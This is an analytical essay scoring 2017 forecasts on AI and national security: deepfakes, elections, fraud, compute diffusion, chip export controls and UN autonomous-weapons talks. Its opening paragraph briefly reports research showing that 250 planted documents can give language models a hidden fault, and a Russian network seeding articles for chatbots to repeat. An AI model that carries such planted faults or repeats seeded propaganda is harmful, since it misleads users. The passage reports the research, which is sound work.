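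Poisoning means planting false or harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, showed that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden fault. Outside the laboratory, a Russian network of websites publishes millions of articles, apparently so that chatbots will repeat them. Researchers writing in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* in 2025 found that 5 percent of the 416 chatbot answers they checked repeated the network's claims. They thought the cause was usually a lack of better sources on the subject.

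Allen and Chan worried about thieves copying the AI tools of armies and spy agencies. Criminals have since obtained capable AI tools, but mainly because developers publish them.

### Forged video and sound

The study forecast that "in the near future" even amateurs would be able to make realistic fake video, sound and documents in quantity. Within six months of the study's publication, hobbyists were putting actresses' faces into pornographic films with a free program. Voice cloning from a short recording became cheap and convincing around 2023. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which turns a typed description into a short, realistic video clip with matching sound.

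People are now poor at spotting fakes. In a 2024 review of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, Diel and colleagues found that people correctly told real from fake 55.5 percent of the time. The margin of error included 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. Many of the studies used older fakes that are easier to recognise than today's.

The capability forecast was right, although fully invented scenes took almost eight years, which is long for "near." Forged faces came within months and forged voices within six years. The effects that Allen and Chan expected from forgery have held up less well.

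| Expected effect | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust erodes | Trust in news has fallen in some countries, for many reasons | Cannot be scored |
| News organisations are fooled | Several cases, usually corrected quickly | Partly right |
| Markets or governments are destabilised | Brief market dips, and no government has fallen | Not yet due |

### Elections and state campaigns

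More people could vote in 2024 than in any earlier year, and many commentators expected a large number of deepfakes. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI-made fakes that spread widely during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections. It found no sign that any changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of political AI content from elections around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. In some of those, candidates used AI to translate a speech or save money on an advertisement. Meta, which has an interest in a low figure, said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year.

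Individual fakes can still be well made and well timed. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a forged news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote.

Experiments help to explain why such fakes have had little effect. When Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed about 5,700 Americans invented political scandals, almost half of those who saw a deepfake video believed it, but about as many believed the same story as a written headline or an audio clip. Forged video was therefore little more persuasive than the lies campaigners could already spread for free.

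States' methods suggest that they have drawn the same conclusion. France's agency against foreign interference, Viginum, documented 77 operations by one Russian network between August 2023 and March 2025. The network used AI, but it also paid people to act in staged videos. In October 2024, US intelligence agencies attributed to Russia a staged video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. In May 2024, OpenAI reported shutting down five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. None rated above two on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads.

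However, AI has made propaganda easier to produce. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-backed website before and after it began using OpenAI's models to write articles. Its daily output more than doubled, and its articles were as persuasive as before in a survey of 880 Americans.

In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. This was the most serious electoral upset of the period, and it did not depend on forgery.

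### Trust, news and markets

Forecasts about trust are hard to score because trust was already changing. Gallup found that 41 percent of Americans trusted the mass media in 2017 and 28 percent in 2025, but that decline began in the 1970s. The Reuters Institute at Oxford, which surveys almost 100,000 people in 48 countries, found in 2025 that trust in news was at 40 percent for the third year in a row.

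Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested the mechanism in 2020 by showing a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 British adults. Few believed it, but many were unsure, and the unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. If people doubt everything, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation gained some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video.

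Doubt about a real video may have done more political damage than any fake. At the end of 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had been ill abroad, looked so stiff in a New Year video that opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as a reason. Forensic analysis later found no evidence of forgery.

In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon fooled some broadcasters, including India's Republic TV, and American share prices fell by about 0.3 percent for a few minutes. Ten years earlier, without any AI, hackers had used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and share prices fell by about three times as much.

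### Fraud

Forgery has done measurable harm through fraud. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was fake. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost nearly $900 million to crimes involving AI, about 4 percent of the roughly $21 billion in reported losses to internet crime. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell whether a voice or a message came from a machine.

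A forgery that fails in an election can still succeed against an accounts department, because a fraudster needs to convince only one person for a few minutes, before that person checks with anybody. A forged political video has to convince the public while journalists, opponents and the supposed speaker are free to deny it.

### Why the capability forecasts did better

Allen and Chan could base their capability forecasts on a visible trend, because generated images had been improving every year since 2014. Extending a trend was the most successful method in Mullins's review of old forecasts. They had no such trend for the effects of forgery on society, which depend on how voters, editors and investors respond.

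The Harvard study's forecast about cyberattack also had better grounds than its forecast about the social effects of forgery. Few people could break into a well-defended network, so cheap tools that replaced their labour removed a real limit on attacks, which rose soon after the tools appeared. But false stories were already easy to write and spread in 2017. The audience's attention and willingness to believe limited propaganda, and better forgery tools did little to increase either.

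Because the study focused on national security, it left out the most common use of deepfakes, which was pornography made without the consent of the people shown. The Dutch company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, and 96 percent were of this kind.

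## Who would be able to build advanced AI

Free software has put hacking and forgery within reach of amateurs, and in the Harvard study Allen and Chan expected AI in general to become similarly accessible. They thought small teams could build powerful systems for under $1 million, and that AI development had "few if any physical markers" for a foreign government to notice. They expected far more actors to field advanced AI than nuclear weapons, which nine states have. They also expected small countries with an edge in the technology to "punch far above their weight".

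These forecasts predicted diffusion, the spread of AI from those who first have it to other states, firms and groups. They have held up poorly for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), because only a few companies can afford to train them. They have held up well for slightly less capable models, which anyone with a suitable server can download and run.

### What others expected

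De Spiegeleire and colleagues, writing in 2017 for militaries like the Dutch one, expected the United States and China to spend so heavily on combat AI that a small country would get better value from even an expensive American product than from developing its own. They therefore advised such countries to watch the frontrunners, buy when a good opportunity arose, and look for niches in wider security work with companies and the public.

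In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz expected commercial AI to spread faster than purely military systems. He also wrote that the cost of computing power might keep all but the wealthiest companies and countries from building high-end AI, leaving others to get it only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. But a trained model is software, and running it takes much less computing power than training it, so it could still spread easily once it existed.

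In the same period, the Oxford philosopher Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness would mostly do good in the short term. Around the arrival of advanced AI, however, he thought that publishing source code and scientific results could narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a rival just behind it might then be unable to win while using any safety method that slowed it down or made its AI perform worse.

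### A training run in 2017 and one in 2026

Google's researchers trained the larger version of the first transformer on eight Nvidia P100 chips in three and a half days. At the speed they assumed for each chip, 9.5 trillion operations a second, the run took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* gives a cost of $670, or about a dollar for each of the run's 672 chip-hours. An earlier estimate, also from Stanford's AI Index, was $930.

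Developers no longer publish such figures for their best models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest recent training run, probably for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. To convert this into chip-hours and dollars, suppose that Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

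| | Transformer, 2017 | Probably Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Chip time | 672 hours on P100s | About 900 million hours on H100s |
| Cost at rental prices | $670 | About $1.8 billion |

The later run used about 57 million times as much computing. It probably cost less than the figure in the table, because large developers don't pay retail prices and newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the cost of the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

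The comparison also makes training in 2017 look slightly cheaper than it was, since the transformer was cheap even by the standards of the time. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained in the same year, took thousands of times as much computing. But a million dollars was still a realistic budget for most leading work. According to Poleg's chart, the most expensive training run of a decade ago cost less than that. GPT-3 cost roughly $4 million to train in 2020, according to the AI Index, so Allen and Chan's figure was out of date for frontier models within three years.

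Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that spending must grow about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 times that Epoch AI reports for training costs. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* put the growth in training costs since 2016 lower, at 2.4 times a year.

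Besides the final training run, developers pay for failed experiments, researchers and the chips used to answer users' questions. Anthropic's computing costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Buildings that satellites can see

In 2017 a foreign government would have had little chance of spotting the machine that trained the transformer, because it would have fitted in a cupboard. The largest known AI data centre today is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. It has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s and could complete the 2026 run in the table in about 25 days if it did nothing else. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

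Outsiders can therefore use photographs to estimate how much computing power a country has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment can support, and Huawei's disclosures about its chips. Its estimate is 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is 5 to 7 percent of Colossus 2, depending on which of Epoch AI's figures one uses for the American site.

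According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

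Allen and Chan were therefore wrong about the physical markers of frontier models. The change matters for verifying any international agreement. It also made data centres military targets, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

A trained model is very hard to detect, though. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive.

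### How frontier results become free

It has become easier each year to get a frontier capability without paying for frontier training. The table pairs well-known closed models with the first open-weight model that roughly matched each one. BLOOM, for example, was as large as GPT-3 but somewhat worse.

| Closed model | Open-weight match | Months between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 |
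| GPT-4, March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

The delay fell from about two years to about half a year. It is probably a little longer for the newest models, since open models trail by eight to ten months on tests their developers have not seen.

Open-weight models can still be expensive to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so R1 needs at least nine of them, in a system that costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Renting is much cheaper, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Better chips explain only a small part of this, because their performance per dollar rises by about half each year. Most of the rest comes from better methods,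 which let smaller models do what only large ones could do before.

Training a model to a fixed level of performance also gets cheaper over time. The transformer cost $670 to train in 2017, and one H100 could repeat that run in about 16 hours for about $30. Training frontier models gets more expensive only because developers keep trying to make them more capable.

Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, speeds up copying because somebody else has already paid to find the solutions. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington further trained an open Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and cost less than $50, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics.

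As Allen and Chan predicted, a small team built a powerful system for far less than $1 million, but only by using models that Alibaba and Google had spent much more to develop. Companies try to prevent others from using their models this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

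Spending alone also spreads capability, with a delay of about two years. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and two years later Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted over 30 such models. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI expects about 30 of those by the start of 2027. But these models come from few countries. More than half of the large models in Epoch AI's data are American and a quarter are Chinese.

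Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or at least fast followers, but none of the four countries has produced a company that competes at the frontier.

Bostrom's warning cannot be judged right or wrong, because he wrote only that openness "could" tighten competition. His reasoning looks sound, however. A company six months ahead can spend at most six months on extra safety work before a rival reaches the same capability. Leading American companies have published much less since 2023, when OpenAI withheld the size and training methods of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Chinese companies have published more, so most of the openness that now shortens the lead comes from companies that are behind.

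### Chip controls since 2022

In 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences for selling certain advanced chips to China, in an attempt to stop AI hardware from spreading. The government has since changed the rules almost every year, often because Nvidia designed a new chip that fell just under the limits.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that compute fast and also have fast links to other chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower links |
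| October 2023 | Link speed no longer matters, and the rule covers Chinese-owned companies abroad | Nvidia designs the H20, which computes slowly but has fast memory |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Memory becomes Huawei's main bottleneck |
| January 2025 | Quotas for most countries in the world | The Trump administration withdraws them in May, before they take effect |
| April 2025 | Ban on the H20 | Trump reverses it in July, then claims 15 percent of the revenue |
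| December 2025 | Approved Chinese customers may buy the faster H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government | A January rule has officials judge each application separately |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and limits on renting chips to China | Too early to tell |

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) gives the dates and terms for the H200. An H200 has more than six times the processing performance of an H20 by the measure used in the export controls, so the December 2025 decision undid much of what the October 2023 rule had achieved.

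Companies also got around the rules without a new chip. The most serious known case concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centres were. Three weeks later a newly created Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. McGuire (2026) recounts the takeover and certification in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*.

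Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year and no experience of running data centres. It still secured Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers could ship it the chips without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other firms kept supplying it. Investigators have not yet established how many of the chips ended up in China.

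Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long played down chip smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

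Nobody has a good count of the chips smuggled into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 had arrived in 2024, but thought the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. If most of them were comparable to the H100, that year's smuggling brought in more computing power than Huawei's Horinger site has now.

The rule of 16 November 2026 addresses several of these gaps. It requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy, a practice that had been legal for four years. McGuire, who favours strict controls, points out that American law still doesn't stop Chinese firms from buying the chips inside the United States. He expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year,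 including a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

### Did the controls slow China?

The controls have clearly limited how much computing power China has. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times Huawei's total computing power. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would still put it about 100 times ahead. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its total computing power in 2028 would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

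People in the Chinese industry agree that chips are the problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company had never lacked money and that its difficulty was the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at under 20 percent. He said American companies could devote huge amounts of computing to new research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers.

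It is much harder to show that the controls have slowed Chinese models. If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be about 17 months behind. Chinese models have trailed by roughly half that, so better methods, distillation and foreign chips must have made up the difference. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, rewrote low-level software to get around the H800's slow links between chips. Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have come with unlimited access to Nvidia's best chips, but the gap would very likely be smaller.

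The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. That much extra computing power would matter to any developer short of chips, which is a good reason to think the export controls have had an effect.

Huang told the senators that America is best served when the whole world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. The strongest argument against the controls is that, in the long term, Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips will make those chips good enough to sell everywhere. There are some signs of this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim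 to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But the Chinese government wants its companies to switch to Chinese chips regardless of American policy. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy it.

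The controls have therefore probably widened the gap in computing power a great deal and the gap in models by some months. They have done little to stop good models from spreading, and may even have encouraged it, because a company without enough chips to serve millions of customers gives up less revenue when it publishes its model for others to run.

### Making, running and applying

The diffusion forecasts get different verdicts for three activities that people in 2017 usually discussed together.

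| Activity | What it takes in 2026 | Who can do it | Forecast of wide spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run, and billions a year for compute | A few American companies, with Chinese ones some months behind | Wrong |
| Running a good model | A server costing a few hundred thousand dollars, or a rented one | Any state and most companies | Right |
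| Applying AI to a task | Data, skilled staff and a willingness to change how people work | Almost anyone in principle, but with very uneven results | Partly right |

The Harvard study's comparison with nuclear weapons was right if read as a claim about who would "field" advanced AI, which is the word Allen and Chan used. Fewer countries make frontier models than have nuclear weapons, but an army or a gang can field a model that somebody else has trained. Ukraine's drone makers did this by retraining models that anyone can download. The study's claim about small teams and $1 million is partly right, since it holds for adapting a model but not for building the best one.

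Both of Horowitz's scenarios came true at the same time. Computing costs priced most countries out of building frontier models, while commercial models just behind the frontier spread quickly.

Applying AI depends most on people and least on chips. According to The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* (2026), 53 percent of the population had adopted generative AI within three years, so access is no longer the main obstacle. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about 64 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 percent in Singapore used it, compared with 28 percent in the United States, which makes the best models but ranked 24th in use.

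### Have small countries gained?

South Korea, Singapore, Israel and the Gulf states are the most promising cases for Allen and Chan's claim. Horowitz named the first three among the countries well placed to gain from AI, and the Gulf states have the money.

South Korea, with about 52 million people, is not a small country, and its influence comes mainly from hardware. Two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the component that Huawei lacks. South Korea's AI models are less important. In 2025 the government chose five teams to build a national model that would not depend on foreign technology. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, a search company, from the program, partly because a component of Naver's model came from Alibaba's Qwen.

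Singapore also relies on Alibaba's Qwen. A state programme there develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and in late 2025 it switched from building on Meta's Llama to building on Qwen. This is a sensible choice for a country of six million, which gets a good model in its own languages without paying for frontier training, but it makes Singapore a skilled user of other people's technology. Singapore matters more to the chip trade than to AI development, and its role in that trade has brought it American licence requirements.

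The United Arab Emirates tried hardest to build its own models. A state institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon in 2023, and it led a popular ranking of open models for a few months. The country could not keep up with rising training costs, and K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, was another adaptation of Qwen.

The Gulf governments have since put most of their money into data centres, which need American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. G42 had earlier cut its ties to Chinese suppliers to satisfy Washington. The Gulf states now have a larger role in the industry than their populations would suggest, but the United States can take it away by refusing export licences.

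Israel is the strongest example in support of the forecast. An officer in charge of assessing AI for its armed forces said in 2017 that AI "can influence every step and small decision in a conflict". According to the Israeli magazine *+972*, software called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. The army disputes this account of how it used the software. Israeli cybersecurity companies also sell worldwide, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cybersecurity company founded by Israelis.

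Even so, Israel depends on foreign companies for the computing that its AI runs on. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

The small-country claim is therefore partly right. Israel and the Gulf states have more influence through AI than their size suggests, but none of them got it by making frontier models. The Hague study's forecast for small militaries has held up better. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system in 2025, much as De Spiegeleire and colleagues had advised smaller members to do. But they overestimated the cost of AI for combat. Ukraine's guidance software cost very little.

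Taiwan and the Netherlands probably have the strongest position among small countries, because every frontier developer needs TSMC's factories and TSMC needs ASML's machines. Their governments are not free to use this position however they like. One of the bills McGuire expects Congress to pass, for example, would ban ASML from selling China its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the best chipmaking tools that Chinese firms can still buy.

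## International rules and bodies

Between 2015 and 2017, people wrote much more about how governments ought to control AI than about what governments would do. Most of their well-known statements are recommendations, which get no score. Nearly all the forecasts come from the Harvard study.

### What people proposed and what they predicted

The 2015 open letter recommended a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped organise the letter, said it was meant to "help move the UN talks along", according to Communications of the ACM (2015). Two years later, Elon Musk and 115 other founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN with a similar warning. ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN* noted that no ban had followed the first letter. The founders timed their letter for the opening of formal UN talks in August 2017, but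 the organisers had cancelled that meeting because several states had not paid their dues.

In a *New York Times* article of July 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed AI research on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory that more than twenty states fund together. Picciano's blog post *Gary Marx*, which gets his surname wrong, says he wanted thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. Marcus feared that neither university laboratories nor the larger ones in industry would succeed. He was wrong about industry, which produced most of the big advances of the next decade. No group of governments has built a CERN for AI. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared a €20 billion plan to CERN, but the plan was for large shared data centres, not a common research programme.

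Proposals for a UN agency, or for inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), mostly became prominent after 2017. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international AI organisation at a conference in February 2018, and OpenAI's leaders suggested an AI equivalent of the IAEA in May 2023. Between 2015 and 2017, the UN did create a small centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, which does research and training but has no power to make or enforce rules.

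In the Harvard study, Allen and Chan argued that outright bans on AI in national security were unrealistic. They expected governments to consider radical measures, as the United States had done with nuclear weapons. They also thought a regime to limit military AI would eventually be necessary, and advised Washington to study which uses it should try to restrict by treaty.

| Claim | Source | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
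|---|---|---|---|
| Outright bans on AI in national security are unrealistic | Harvard study | No state has accepted one | Right |
| Governments will consider radical measures | Harvard study | Washington forced a company to withdraw its best models in 2026 | Right |
| A regime to limit military AI will eventually be necessary | Harvard study | Many talks and no binding limits | Not yet due |
| China will have a first set of AI laws by 2025 | China's 2017 plan | Rules on algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots by 2023 | Target met |

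The forecast about bans was right, but it was easy to make because campaigners never asked for a ban on all military AI. As CNAS (2022) pointed out, a ban on every military application is probably infeasible because AI, unlike landmines or missiles, has many civilian uses, but governments could still prohibit or regulate particular military uses. Autonomous weapons are one such use, and Allen and Chan's forecast doesn't show whether a ban on those alone could succeed.

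### An expert group that needs everyone's consent

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and the 2015 signatories cited that ban as one of their precedents. The newest protocol, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after wars (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

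Diplomats and experts met informally to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the convention's Fifth Review Conference, held about every five years, created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group first met in November 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. The Sixth Review Conference in 2021 did not give the group a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and instead told it to "elaborate" possible measures.

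In 2023 the members gave the experts a more precise task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The experts could draft the contents of an agreement but not say whether it would be a treaty. They had ten days of meetings a year and were to finish "preferably before the end of 2025". The mandate was the group's first to last three years, according to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

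Under the experts' draft, states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the existing laws of war and regulate the rest, with a requirement for "context appropriate human judgment and control". By November 2025, 44 governments, including France and Germany, held that the draft was already "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate", in a joint paper to the United Nations (2025). The convention's annual meeting that month lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. The regional groups had struggled to find a chair, and the candidate they found accepted on the understanding that there would be no general debate.

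The experts spent 2026 trying to save the draft. In March their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that they risked being "overtaken by technological developments" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). In the final week of talks, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said that the American position had hardened over six months (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The United States wanted guidelines, arguing that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. The United States formally asked at least six countries to back it.

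The group's chair told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). But Løvold describes the report as heavily watered down, so its adoption shows only that every state could accept the weakened text.

### The votes in New York

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and no state has a veto there. Since 2023 the committee has voted each autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons.

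| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The totals have hardly changed, but the United States voted for the first resolution and against the last two. The requests have become stronger. In 2023 the states in favour asked the Secretary-General for a report, and on 29 October 2026 they called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The resolutions are not binding. They show how isolated the opponents are, though those opponents include two of the countries with the most advanced programmes.

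António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in 2023 for a legally binding agreement by 2026. In den Bosch said in March that states would realistically miss that date. Some accounts say Guterres wanted only to start negotiations by 2026, and states missed that goal too.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with two proposals for a treaty mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Support was growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Midway through the conference, it counted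 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

Russia delayed the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). The delegates then argued about the mandate behind closed doors, and almost every new version had weaker wording. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

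| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
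| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The wording matters because a protocol binds every state that ratifies it, while "an instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a set of non-binding recommendations. "Negotiate" implies that states intend to reach an agreement, while "elaborate" implies only that they will work on a text. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form for the instrument.

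Russia did the most to block progress. It delayed the agenda, and on the last night it rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Other delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States pressed for voluntary norms and, according to Løvold, joined Russia in weakening the text. Israel also opposed binding rules.

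Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account is informal talk from outside the meetings. Reuters, in a report that Chronicle.lu carried, also blames Russia for weakening the outcome and describes hours of argument over a few words. The American role on the final night is harder to judge. The United States had no need to object to "negotiate" while Russia was doing so, and nobody knows whether it would have accepted the word if Russia had.

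Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Beatrice Fihn of Lex International told the Associated Press that the decision was "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

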